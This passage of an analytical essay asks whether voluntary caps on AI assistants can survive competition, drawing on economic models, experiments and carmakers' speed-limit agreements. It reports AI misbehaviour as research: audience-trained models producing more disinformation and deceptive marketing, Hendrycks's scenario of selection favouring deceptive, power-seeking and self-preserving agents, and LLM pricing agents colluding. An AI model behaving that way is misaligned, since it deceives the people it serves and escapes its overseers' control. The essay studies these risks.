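Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market where mistakes cost money. In the market where tokens cost money, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and output fell from 309 to 160 tokens per answer. Models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, so charging for tokens also selected against accuracy. The surviving prompts in that market included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". The agents could not have planned this, because the researchers never told them the payment rule and gave them no feedback or memory.

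Rewording alone doesn't explain the fall. In a third version, which had no payments and replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though the rise was not statistically significant.

Selection in this market was much harsher than in any real one. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth. Wrong answers also earned full payment, which would happen in a real market only if customers never checked. The result that applies to caps is that a market can change a trait that has no price of its own if it comes with one that does. For example, customers might pay for an assistant that doesn't give up on difficult programming tasks. If the training that produces this persistence also makes the assistant more persistent in general, it will search longer for a flat too, even though customers didn't ask for that.

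Competition in the token market can also favour agents that do less, as when providers ration compute to save money. But these limits loosen as computing gets cheaper, whether or not Mara has an adequate flat.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when a developer trains a model on what its audience likes. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about the news. Each model wrote two versions of a text, and twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In a variant, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the texts for false claims, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

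The trained models usually won more often than the originals, but in nine of the ten cases they misbehaved more, despite instructions to stay truthful. In the worst case, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. With a second simulated audience, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but disinformation in election texts was unchanged on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

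The abstract of El and Zou's paper makes the results look tidier than they are. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.3% of Llama's pitches to 2.6%. For elections, the abstract pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. El and Zou did confirm the gain in persuasiveness with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

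A cap might fare worse under the same training than truthfulness, which is a side constraint. A small untruth wins over an audience only sometimes. But if users rate an assistant by the flat it finds, then whenever the cap binds, an assistant that stops at a flat scoring 70 loses to one that goes on to find a 90. A developer that wanted to keep the cap would have to reward stopping in the same training that rewards results.

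How well a cap withstands this pressure may depend on how the developer builds it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. If a designer gives both aims fixed weights, a valuable enough task always outweighs the rule. A cap built as a fixed penalty for excess would therefore fail on the biggest tasks, where it matters most. If the agent has instead learned the rule from experience, later training that rewards only completion gradually weakens it. In their model, the time needed to reverse this learning in an agent with full memory grows in proportion to how deeply it learned the rule, though the agent may start breaking the rule well before then. A prohibition built into the agent survives any amount of later training, but it can't adapt if it was a mistake.

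The results concern an idealised learner and some small neural networks, so they are at most suggestive for commercial assistants. But they favour budgets over trained habits of moderation, because a separate program that cuts the assistant off after forty messages stays the same when the model changes. Competition can still lead to the program's removal, but someone at the company has to decide to remove it.

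### Who does the selecting?

Hendrycks (2023) expects competition to remove far more than caps. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argues that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection: AI systems vary, later ones inherit features from earlier ones, and some spread more than others. In a scenario that he calls speculative, some companies replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Their agents generally do better because they have more options, and companies with less capable designs copy the more capable ones. He expects that, over many generations, the most successful agents will deceive people, seek power and preserve themselves.

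Lifting a cap can't make the best available result worse for the user, except in dealings where a cap on one side changes how the other side behaves. An assistant that may go up to 90 can still stop at 70 when 70 is all the user wants.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems can meet the three conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, but people control which dogs breed. For many breeds, people have favoured meek and obedient animals, and they often put down aggressive ones. In domesticated evolution, Boudry and Friederich write, "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". AI systems are domesticated in this sense, since people decide which ones to develop, release and buy, and will try to weed out systems that seem selfish or deceitful. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems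 that copied themselves without human control would be a grave danger. In a later Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry still grants that selection works as well on software as on living things, so the disagreement is largely about who does the selecting.

This is a good reply to the fear of selfish machines, since a customer has no use for an assistant that puts its own survival ahead of finding her a flat. But it gives no reason to expect caps to survive, because a breeder would want the uncapped assistant, which is obedient, tireless and devoted to its owner. The cap benefits landlords with full inboxes and families who search by hand, but they don't choose Mara's assistant. Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that people have bred some dogs to fight, that armies may breed AI systems to kill, and that "domesticated" therefore doesn't mean "safe". They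 also acknowledge that a market can produce outcomes that no participant intended.

Developers also act as breeders, and they could select for restraint even if customers don't. Whether they can afford to depends on firms and prices, which the analogy with dogs doesn't cover.

### Can a firm that values its cap keep it?

*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) shows that, under fairly general conditions, fiercer competition does not force firms to be less scrupulous, contrary to a common assumption. Its model covers firms that care about ethics as well as profit and sell to customers who may prefer less ethical behaviour.

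Suppose a developer spends 10 euros a month to serve each customer. It would give up 4 euros of profit per customer to keep a cap that spares other people a nuisance, while each customer would pay 3 euros to have the cap removed. If uncapped rivals charge 15 euros, the developer can keep its customers by charging 12. It then earns 2 euros of profit per customer, plus the 4 euros that the cap is worth to it, for a total of 6. Without the cap it would earn 5, so it keeps the cap.

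Now suppose tougher competition pushes the rivals' price down to 13. With the cap, the developer charges 10 and gets 0 + 4 = 4. Without it, the developer gets 3. The cap is still better by 1, because the price cut reduced both profits by the same amount.

In general, let a be the strictness of the cap, φ(a) what customers would pay to avoid it, c(a) the cost of serving one customer, and αW(a) the value the firm puts on the benefit to others. Customers respond to the price plus φ(a), which is called the net price. If the net price is q and D(q) customers buy at that price, the firm's total payoff is

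(q − φ(a) − c(a) + αW(a)) × D(q).

The strictness a appears only inside the brackets. At any net price, the best choice of a therefore maximises αW(a) − φ(a) − c(a), which does not depend on the demand curve. More rivals make demand more sensitive to price, so a cap loses the firm more customers, but they also shrink the profit on each customer, and the two effects cancel.

Three conditions are sufficient for this:

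- The firm is consequentialist, meaning that it weighs the effects of its conduct in proportion to how much it sells.
- Prices are flexible, so a firm can compensate customers for a feature they dislike.
- The cost of behaving more ethically rises in proportion to output.

According to this result, whether a developer keeps the cap depends on how much its owners value it compared with how much customers mind it. The number of rivals makes no difference. A developer that valued the cap at 2 euros would remove it even as a monopolist.

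Each condition could fail for assistants, most obviously the one about prices. A developer can't cut the price of a free assistant to make up for its cap. Suppose every provider has to charge 15 euros, which leaves a profit of 5 per customer. If competition is weak, the cap drives away a tenth of the developer's customers. For every customer it would have had without the cap, the developer then gets (5 + 4) × 0.9 = 8.1, compared with 5 if it drops the cap. If competition is strong, the cap drives away 60% of customers, so the developer gets only 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 and drops the cap. The common view that competition removes caps is therefore right when prices are fixed.

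High fixed prices can make a developer more likely to drop the cap, because each lost customer means more lost profit. If the cap drives away 30% of customers, the developer keeps it when the profit per customer is 5 (6.3 with the cap against 5 without) but drops it when the profit is 15 (13.3 against 15). Dewatripont and Tirole (2019), in *Incentives and Ethics*, an earlier version of the work, likewise report that when fees are constrained, unethical behaviour is more likely the higher the fee and the more competitive the market. They consider constrained fees a good approximation for many medical, app and franchising markets.

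The other failure affects the most principled firms. If the rivals' price falls to 12, the developer has to charge 9 for something that costs it 10. It would still rather keep the cap, since −1 + 4 = 3 is more than the 2 it would get without one, but it can't lose a euro per customer indefinitely. When competition is that intense, firms that must break even imitate less ethical ones. Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that highly ethical suppliers and non-profits may need protection from competition with profit-seeking firms, and they prefer this to weakening competition across the whole market.

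Developers of large models may reach this point sooner than the example suggests, because they also have to recover the cost of training. If training costs 3 euros per customer per month, the developer already makes a loss when its rivals charge 15, since it earns only 2 euros per customer before training costs. A wealthy owner or patient investors could cover the gap, but the cap would then last only as long as they kept paying.

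Market selection can still work against a capped developer that breaks even, because it has less money to invest. At a rival price of 15, the capped developer earns 2 euros per customer and the uncapped one earns 5. No customers have switched, because the lower price made up for the cap, but the uncapped firm has two and a half times as much per customer to spend on its next model. Dewatripont and Tirole's result concerns how a given set of firms behaves and doesn't cover what happens as some outgrow others. If the better-funded firm's next assistant is better at everything, customers will leave the capped one for reasons unrelated to its cap.

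### Is the pressure strong enough?

Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* (2026) treats competition as the main objection to its claim that developers should think hard about how their systems behave. It concedes that competition could push companies towards maximally helpful AI, and that users can get around an AI's character by splitting up tasks or changing its instructions. But it argues that these constraints are fairly loose, and three of its reasons are relevant to caps.

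There will probably be only a handful of leading companies, and firms with very different cultures can all succeed. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ noticeably. If AI progresses fast enough, the market may not have time to eliminate choices that make only a small or moderate difference to profit. The selection model supports this for a mild cap, since at a d of 1% the capped share takes 18 years to fall to 10%. At a d of 10% it takes less than two years. That is a short time for a technology to remake the economy, though some forecasts of AI progress are even faster.

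Having few companies in a market helps a cap survive mainly because those companies have comfortable profits. Customers still mind the cap just as much, and they can switch if even one rival is uncapped. A small group of companies can also watch one another closely and quickly copy a successful change. A cap would be safest in the scenario Forethought imagines, where a single company leads at a crucial moment and faces none of the usual competitive pressure. The cap would then depend on what that company wants, and a company with such a lead might be the one whose ambitions most need a cap.

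Forethought's second reason is that some behaviour barely affects an assistant's market share because it rarely matters to users. Constitutional crises are rare, so customers don't choose an assistant for how it would act in one. Other behaviour may annoy users, but too mildly to make anyone switch. Whether a cap matters to users depends on where the developer sets it. A cap that stops Mara's assistant at the first adequate flat limits her whenever she wants a better one, as people in a competitive city often do. A cap that only stops a campaign to take over an entire market would almost never limit a tenant, and might do more good.

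The selection model can understate the effect of a cap that rarely binds, though, because it counts all tasks equally. Suppose a firm gives its assistant 999 routine tasks worth 1 each and one big campaign worth 999. If the cap halves the value of the campaign and doesn't affect the other tasks, it binds on one task in a thousand and the formula gives a d of 0.05%, but the firm loses a quarter of the assistant's total value. The few customers who would gain most from removing a high cap also have the most money to spend on an uncapped assistant.

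The last reason is path dependence. People don't yet have firm expectations about AI, and Forethought thinks several stable outcomes are possible. In one, users expect AI to have ethical commitments and are horrified when it helps with something unethical. In another, they see it as an extension of their own will and expect help with anything legal. Companies would then build what people expected. Employees' habits, training data, and the use of each generation of AI to help develop the next would reinforce the pattern.

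If customers came to find uncapped assistants distasteful, φ(a) in Dewatripont and Tirole's model would turn negative, and a cap would attract customers. This is possible, and people do have customs about acceptable competition. But a custom needs time to form while caps are common, and they aren't common now. OpenAI's published rules already treat a user's lawful goals as hers to pursue, with no general ceiling. Path dependence therefore works against caps for now, because a developer that introduced one would be taking away something users are used to having.

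## Can a cap be an advantage in the market?

A cap may also benefit users, even though it limits what an assistant will do for them. Other people may deal more openly with an assistant when they know what it won't do. Rivals may change their plans once they see how an agent will behave. And some people want protection from their own impulses. In all these cases, customers could choose a capped assistant out of self-interest, and competition would then favour the cap.

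### A restriction that other people can see

People have long restricted themselves to win trust, for example by posting a bond or putting money in escrow. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) applies this idea to the choice of an AI agent. In its model, people meet in random pairs and play one round of the prisoner's dilemma through their agents. In the paper's example, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

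Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they defect whenever they can. Conditional cooperators also enjoy a bonus of 3 when both sides cooperate, which makes mutual cooperation worth 6 to them. Suppose a conditional cooperator thinks her partner will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating is worth 6q to her and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. She cooperates if 6q is at least 1 + 4q, so q must be at least one half.

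In general, let T be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection, S the payoff from cooperating against a defector, and b the bonus. The threshold is then

κ = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S).

With the numbers above, κ = 1 / (3 + 3 − 5 + 1 − 0) = 1/2.

Nobody can see who is selfish, and q can't be higher than the share of conditional cooperators in the population. If that share is 30%, even the conditional cooperators defect, although they would have liked to cooperate with one another, and everyone gets 1.

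Ao and Wu then let each person choose between two free AI agents. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI leaves the decision open. Each player sees the other's choice of AI before acting. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI cooperates when she meets a moral AI, because she gets 6 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. A selfish person with an unconstrained AI defects against a moral AI and gets 5.

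Suppose nobody uses the moral AI yet. The first conditional cooperator to adopt it gets 6 in the 30% of meetings where her partner is also a conditional cooperator, and 0 in the rest. Her average is 1.8, compared with 1 if she keeps the unconstrained AI, so she adopts it. With a share x of conditional cooperators, adopting gives her a higher average when 6x is greater than 1. A visible restriction therefore lowers the share needed for any cooperation from one half to one sixth.

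Many conditional cooperators don't use the moral AI, because when two of them meet, one moral AI is enough to reassure both. If conditional cooperators make up 30% of the population, about 53% of them use it, or 16% of the population. That is still a real market for a restricted product when the unrestricted one is free. These customers choose the moral AI because it lacks an option, contrary to Hendrycks's expectation that having fewer options will make restricted systems lose.

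### Why the demand disappears

The moral AI's users are happy with their choice, but in material terms they do worse than everyone else. At a share of 30%, the average payoffs without the bonus are:

| Person and agent | Average material payoff |
|---|---|
| Selfish, unconstrained AI | 1.64 |
| Conditional cooperator, unconstrained AI | 1.32 |
| Conditional cooperator, moral AI | 0.90 |

Selfish people gain the most from the moral AI, though none of them use it. Before it existed, everyone got a payoff of 1. Now selfish people get more when they meet a partner who can't defend herself.

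Ao and Wu assume that the higher-earning kind of person slowly becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. When it reaches 20%, only 4% of the population use the moral AI, and at one sixth nobody does. Everyone then defects again, both kinds of people earn 1, and the decline stops. The moral AI has "liquidated" its own market and left fewer conditional cooperators than there were at the start.

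How much this should worry a developer depends on how fast preferences change. If people take generations to become more selfish, a product could sell well for decades before its market disappeared. The process could be much quicker among firms, since a firm that keeps losing money to less scrupulous partners may close or copy them within a few years. The model also leaves out reputation. Its players meet once and never learn how a partner treated others. If they could learn this, a business that exploited every moral AI it met might run out of partners.

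### Hidden choices, leaks and refusals

The moral AI is attractive only if others can tell that someone is using it. Ao and Wu consider a version in which each player sees the other's choice with probability ρ. If ρ is above one third, adoption requires a share of conditional cooperators greater than 1/(6ρ). If partners notice the restriction only half the time, the required share rises from one sixth to one third, and a population with 30% conditional cooperators buys no moral AI at all. Lower visibility also protects cooperative people from selection, because they stop exposing themselves to exploitation sooner.

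A restriction that occasionally fails has the opposite effect. Suppose the moral AI leaves its user free to defect 10% of the time and her partner can't tell when this happens. Conditional cooperators still trust it, since 90% cooperation is well above their threshold of one half. The user keeps their trust, and when the restriction fails she can sometimes avoid being exploited or exploit someone else. The share needed for adoption falls slightly, from 16.7% to 15.5%. This gives developers an awkward incentive to offer a restriction that seems reliable but occasionally fails, because their customers would prefer it. With these payoffs, the result holds only if the restriction fails less than a third of the time.

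The right to refuse a partner can remove the exploitation altogether. Suppose anyone can walk away after seeing the other side's AI, in which case both get 0.5. Then there is an equilibrium in which everyone, including selfish people, uses the moral AI, because its users turn away anyone who doesn't. Everyone gets 3, so selfish people have no advantage.

However, if only 10% of the population are conditional cooperators, they may use the moral AI among themselves and refuse everyone else, while selfish people trade with one another. The cooperators then average 0.75 and the selfish people 0.95, because most of the cooperators' meetings end in a refusal. Restricted agents therefore benefit from refusing others only when there are enough restricted agents to trade with.

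An agent could also inspect the other side's agent before deciding whether to cooperate. Ao and Wu cite Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that programs able to read one another's code can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Two agents that cooperate only with their own kind would get 3 each. Against an unconstrained AI they would defect and get 1, so selfish people could no longer collect 5 from them. A developer could design a capped assistant the same way, so that it holds back only when the assistants it faces do too.

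Parents have tried something similar without software. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an American campaign called Wait Until 8th, in which parents promise not to give their children smartphones until at least the end of eighth grade. The promise takes effect only when ten families from the same school year have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. More than 145,000 families have joined since 2017. Parents can find out fairly easily whether a classmate has a phone, but an assistant would need a way to check another company's software.

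### From a forbidden action to a ceiling

Ao and Wu's moral AI has a side constraint, since it can't defect no matter what its user wants. A ceiling on a goal gives other people less assurance, because an assistant that wants only an adequate result may still lie to get one. A partner who knows about the ceiling still doesn't know whether to trust what the assistant says.

The argument does apply when exceeding the limit is itself the harm that others fear. In the race for the flat, cooperating means sending few messages, which a message budget ensures. Mara's budget could then lead Jonas to hold back too, but only if he can see it before he decides how hard to search and would rather match her restraint than take advantage of it. She can hardly count on either condition among hundreds of applicants who never meet.

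In a negotiation, a visible ceiling can be a weakness. Suppose a used car is worth 14,000 euros to a buyer, and the seller would accept 9,000. The buyer's assistant regards any price up to 12,000 as good enough. A seller who knows this will ask for 12,000. Now suppose instead that the assistant can't spend more than 10,000. A seller who knows this will ask for 10,000, because he can't get more. The spending limit restricts what the buyer gives up and the ceiling restricts what she tries to gain, so only the spending limit strengthens her position. (It would also cost her the car if the seller's lowest price turned out to be 11,000.)

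The other side in a negotiation can rely on a useful cap only if it covers everything the user does. In the model each person has one agent, but a real user could send a capped assistant to negotiate while an uncapped one looks for alternatives in the background. The other side would have to know about both assistants to rely on the cap.

Technical ways to show that an agent has a limit are at an early stage. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, which requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" listing its provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. The card doesn't certify what the agent will refuse to do. A reader might look up the provider's published rules, but those may let the agent's user change the relevant limit.

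### Agents that rivals can see

A visible agent can also influence competitors. In *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985, reprinted 1989), the economist John Vickers applies to firms an idea familiar from bargaining, that people can get better results by sending a representative whose preferences differ from their own. He quotes Schelling's observation that extortionists employ thugs because a thug will carry out threats that his employer might shrink from.

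In Vickers's example, a company considers entering a market that another firm has to itself. Once the newcomer has entered, an incumbent manager who cares about profit will accept it, since a price war would cost more. The newcomer expects this and enters. If the incumbent's manager is known to enjoy price wars, the newcomer stays out, and the incumbent keeps its monopoly profits and earns more than it would under a manager who tried to maximise profit.

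In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) analyse markets with two firms where each owner pays a manager according to a mix of profit and sales revenue. The managers know each other's contracts when they compete. Suppose the price is 24 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs 12 to make. If both managers care only about profit, each firm makes 4 units, the price is 16, and each firm earns 4 per unit, for a total profit of 16.

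Now suppose one owner gives the manager a goal that weights profit at 75% and revenue at 25%. Because revenue ignores costs, the manager acts as if a unit cost 9 instead of 12, and makes 6 units. The rival's manager still cares only about profit, and the best response to 6 units is to cut output to 3. The price falls to 15, which leaves a profit of 3 per unit. The firm with the aggressive manager earns 6 × 3 = 18, and its rival earns 3 × 3 = 9.

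The other owner has the same incentive. When both owners choose their contracts, each gives revenue a weight of 20%, each firm makes 4.8 units, and the price is 14.4. Each firm earns 4.8 × 2.4 = 11.52, less than if both owners had rewarded profit alone. If only one owner went back to rewarding profit alone, that owner's firm would earn even less, 10.24.

In this kind of market, a cap is a disadvantage. If a firm's assistant could never produce more than 3 units, a profit-maximising rival would produce 4.5. The capped firm would earn 13.5 and its rival 20.25. The market rewards an agent that pursues sales further than an uncapped assistant would, past the point where they are worth having for their own sake.

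A rigid rule can give some protection. Fershtman and Judd point out that an owner could order the manager to produce a fixed amount, which a rival can't influence. If one firm always makes 4 units, the aggressive manager in the example makes 5.5 and earns the other owner only 13.75, so aggression no longer pays. This works because the rule stops the firm from cutting output in response to its rival, which a ceiling alone does not do. Owners also dislike fixed orders when demand or costs are uncertain, because they want managers to adjust to actual conditions.

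### When restraint pays, and who pays for it

The result reverses when firms with somewhat different products compete by setting prices. A profit-seeking firm responds to a rival's higher price by raising its own. Each owner therefore wants a manager who is known to keep sales low, and Fershtman and Judd show that owners will pay managers to do so.

For example, suppose each firm sells 24 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and a unit costs 6. If both managers care only about profit, both charge 12 and earn 72. If one owner makes its manager less keen on sales, that firm charges about 12.43 and the other raises its price to 12.11. This restraint raises the first firm's profit to 72.3 and its rival's even more, to 74.6. If both owners do this, each firm charges about 12.55 and earns 75.

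The table compares the two kinds of market. Where only one owner changes the manager's incentives, that owner's profit comes first.

| | Neither owner does | One owner does | Both owners do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms choose quantities** (more aggressive manager) | 16 and 16 | 18 and 9 | 11.52 each |
| **Firms choose prices** (more restrained manager) | 72 and 72 | 72.3 and 74.6 | 75 each |

So competition can sustain restraint without regulation, but the firms' customers pay higher prices as a result. In the price example, restraint moves the price from 12 towards the 15 that a single owner of both firms would charge. When firms choose quantities instead, aggressive managers bring the price down from 16 to 14.4, which benefits customers. A shop whose sales assistant never tries to win over a competitor's customers could therefore have much the same effect as a cartel. *Delegation in Strategic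 Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) raises the related concern that the AI systems which improve matching and pricing can also make tacit coordination easier.

Restraint towards a rival differs from restraint towards customers. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one version of GPT-4o, a model since superseded, to maximise its own payoff and another to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both versions and the ordinary model then set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. When the prompt nudged them towards collusion, all three charged more than the competitive price. The ordinary model charged the most, close to the monopoly price, and the "moral" version charged the least. When the prompt stressed competition, the moral version charged well below the competitive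 price. Presumably, a cap on a seller's profit margin would also lower prices, while a cap on its sales would raise them.

There are several reasons to doubt that caps will survive this way in practice:

- The other side has to know the agent's incentives. Fershtman and Judd think managers would learn one another's contracts over time, since firms seldom change them. A company can change an AI agent's instructions between one deal and the next without anyone outside noticing.
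- The effect fades as the number of firms grows, because no single owner can move the market. With very many firms, owners go back to rewarding profit alone.
- The contrast between price and quantity competition depends on limited contracts. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, show that if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives, both kinds of competition lead to the same outcome. Owners may well have that much control over AI agents.

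### Limits that people set for themselves

Some customers want a limit even if nobody else finds out about it. The best evidence comes from smartphones. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their phones that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set a daily time limit for each. When the time ran out, the app blocked access, and any change to a limit took effect only the next day.

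Participants did not have to set limits and were not paid to do so. About 89% of the group set limits low enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had such limits more than three weeks after the last survey. Over twelve weeks, the group spent 22 minutes a day less on these apps than people without the feature, a 16% reduction. The researchers also asked participants to choose between keeping the feature for three more weeks and receiving various sums of money, and a small random share of them got what they chose. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for that period.

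People will therefore pay to limit their use of a product they like, which the experiments on AI agents have not yet shown. But the surveys asked participants how much time they would ideally spend on each app and encouraged them to set limits to match. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. They also note that the volunteers weren't representative of American adults. In their 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues report that most big platforms and devices already offer time limits, but people rarely use them, partly because the settings are hard to find.

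The limits also saved only 22 minutes a day, compared with the 53 they would have saved if applied strictly to people's earlier habits. The gap arose mainly because users could postpone a limit when they reached it. Some users, chosen at random, could do so immediately, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and a further group couldn't postpone at all. Anyone could also opt out of the limits permanently, and about 4% did.

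It is hard to design a limit that restrains people but isn't so rigid that they might regret it and delete the app. A short wait before the limit lifts may be enough when temptation passes quickly. Most built-in tools, including Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, let users override a limit at once. A company that earns money from the time people spend on its products has little reason to make overriding harder.

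A personal limit may become easier to live with over time. In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. People used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted. They still used them 19 minutes a day less than others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. If AI assistants are similarly habit-forming, a period with a cap could reduce the desire to remove it. That would be the opposite of Ao and Wu's result, in which using the restricted product reduces demand for it. But scrolling is a leisure habit, so it's unclear whether people would get used to a less thorough assistant in the same way.

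Assistants could offer similar limits on shopping, gambling or late-night conversations. Users would have a reason to want these limits, and a developer could charge for them. But users can remove them, if only after a delay, so they do little for other people who want a user to stop. A user who limits her evenings on Instagram because she regrets them may also see no reason to limit something she doesn't regret, such as writing to four hundred landlords.

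### Which caps could last without help?

A cap has a good chance of surviving competition if the user wants it for herself, as with a spending lock. Otherwise, someone she deals with has to want it and be able to see it, check it and reward her for it. The reward could be a better price, access to information, or a willingness to deal with her at all. Budgets have an advantage because they are the easiest caps to audit.

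Landlords can insist on capped assistants. A rental website could accept applications only from assistants with a certified limit on messages, which would give tenants a selfish reason to choose one. But the website could also count the messages itself and block any over the limit. If the other side can observe an assistant's conduct directly, it can also limit that conduct, so the assistant's design hardly matters.

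A developer's cap is more valuable to the people its assistant deals with when it covers something they can't observe. A landlord, for instance, might want to know that an applicant's assistant isn't holding a dozen other flats in reserve. The rental website can't see what the assistant does on other sites, but the developer can. A developer that limited how many flats its assistant could accept at once, and let independent auditors confirm the limit, could give landlords an assurance they would value, and its users might get quicker replies.

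This doesn't help people who have no dealings with the user. Families who search for a flat by hand have no deal to refuse and no better price to offer. The same is true of much of the public when a large company uses assistants to take over a market. The company's suppliers and customers do deal with it, but those who depend on it can't easily refuse to. A cap may be well worth having for these people, but it brings the user nothing in return, so its survival depends on a developer that is willing to accept the disadvantage.

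## How long have voluntary limits lasted among competitors?

Several times since the 1970s, car and motorcycle makers have limited the speed or power of their products although no law required it and some customers wanted more. Some of these limits have lasted for decades, but customers gave up little under most of them, and makers often adopted them to avoid legislation.

### Japan's 280 horsepower

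The Japanese phrase for this kind of restraint is *jishu-kisei*, which The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008) translates as "mutual self-restraint". In the mid-1970s, Japan's police and government were worried about bosozoku, street gangs who sped around on motorcycles and in cars and ignored traffic laws. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers' Association (JAMA) responded by suggesting that carmakers fit speed limiters and stop marking speedometers above 180 km/h.

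Japanese carmakers later limited engine power. Engineering Community's newsletter article *15 Years at 276 HP* dates the limit to 1989 and names Toyota, Nissan, Honda, Mazda, Mitsubishi and Subaru as observing it. They kept to 280 metric horsepower, or 276 in the units used in Britain and America. According to The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History*, Itaru Koeda of JAMA called for an end to the agreement in July 2004, telling the press that the association had found no relationship between speed and road deaths. On 7 October 2004, Honda introduced a new Legend, its largest luxury saloon, with a 300-horsepower engine (Honda, 2004).

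The limit lasted about fifteen years on paper but was weaker in practice. Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained* calls it "comical at best" and mentions a limited-edition Subaru, the Impreza S201, that had as much power as the Legend before the Legend existed. The makers seem to have been more careful about the figures they published than about the engines they built. A rival can easily check a brochure, but has to buy and test a car to find out how much power the engine produces. Similarly, the developer of an AI assistant could leave a cap in its published rules for years while each new model went a little further past it.

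It isn't clear whether Honda broke the agreement or the trade body, JAMA, released it. Car Throttle credits the Legend with ending the agreement, and adds that every manufacturer knew the others would follow as soon as one broke it openly, which they did. But JAMA had given up on the limit three months earlier. Honda must have designed the engine well before that, so JAMA may only have been acknowledging a break it knew was coming. In both accounts, makers outside the agreement also contributed to its end. European and American companies were selling ever more powerful cars, and the Japanese were losing business to them abroad. This is leakage, the movement of demand to products that a limit doesn't cover.

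The voluntary limit on cars' top speed outlasted the limit on their power. In 2008, The Japan Times still described Japan as the world leader in automotive moderation, partly because of its speed limiters. Japan's top legal speed was then 100 km/h, so a limiter set at 180 km/h did not affect drivers who obeyed the law, whereas more power would have let them accelerate faster at any speed.

### Germany's 250 km/h

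The German limit is closer to a cap on a lawful goal, because people may drive as fast as their cars will go on parts of the autobahn. According to Just Auto, BMW introduced it in 1987 on a twelve-cylinder 7 Series, defusing an attempt to legislate autobahn speed limits. Mercedes, Audi and others adopted the same limit, but Porsche never did. Jalopnik's *Why Did So Many German Performance Cars Cap Their Top Speed* traces the agreement to the 1970s and to pressure from the Green Party. That party formed only in 1980, so the 1987 date is more believable.

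The agreement weakened at the top of the market. Just Auto describes Audi, BMW and Lexus looking for ways to match faster models from Mercedes and Porsche, with BMW considering a limit as high as 320 km/h for its M sports models. European Rubber Journal's *Carmakers are dropping 250kph speed limiters* explains that such cars appeal to carmakers because the profit on each one is high, though few people buy them. Most other German performance cars kept the limiter, but BMW and others now let buyers pay extra to raise the limit.

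Developers might likewise sell exemptions from a high cap on assistants to the few customers it restricts. If the cap was meant to stop large companies from taking over markets, this would be the worst outcome, because the cap would still apply to everyone except those companies.

German legislators never imposed a general speed limit on motorways, even after carmakers began to abandon their own limits. Fortune (2020) reported that slightly more than half of Germans wanted a limit of 130 km/h, while the big carmakers opposed one. A spokesperson for Daimler, which owned Mercedes, said it was a good idea "not to restrict customers, but offer products they want". The same drivers may want both a fast car and a general limit.

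### The fastest motorcycle in the world

During the 1990s, motorcycle makers competed to sell the fastest production bike. Honda's Super Blackbird, which reached 176 mph, held the title until Suzuki brought out the Hayabusa in 1999. Cycle World's *The Suzuki Hayabusa* reports that the magazine's radar gun clocked the Hayabusa at 194 mph (312 km/h). By then there were rumours of new laws and import bans, according to the National Motor Museum's *Suzuki GSX1300R Hayabusa*, and European and Japanese makers agreed to limit their bikes to 300 km/h from 2000. Jalopnik's *The History Of The Gentlemen's Agreement That Capped Motorcycle Speed* reports that Kawasaki's American branch admitted its new ZX-12R could have gone faster.

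The motorcycle limit has held up better than the other two agreements. Cycle World says it has never recorded a production bike going faster than the Hayabusa did in 1999. One exception to the limit was MV Agusta, a small Italian maker, which named a 2007 model the F4 R 312 after its claimed top speed in km/h. This doesn't appear to have restarted the competition to build the fastest bike.

One reason may be that the makers gained little from the race. Only one motorcycle can be the fastest, so each company had to keep spending just to avoid falling behind. The agreement saved all of them that expense. It even suited Suzuki, whose record nobody could now beat without breaking the agreement.

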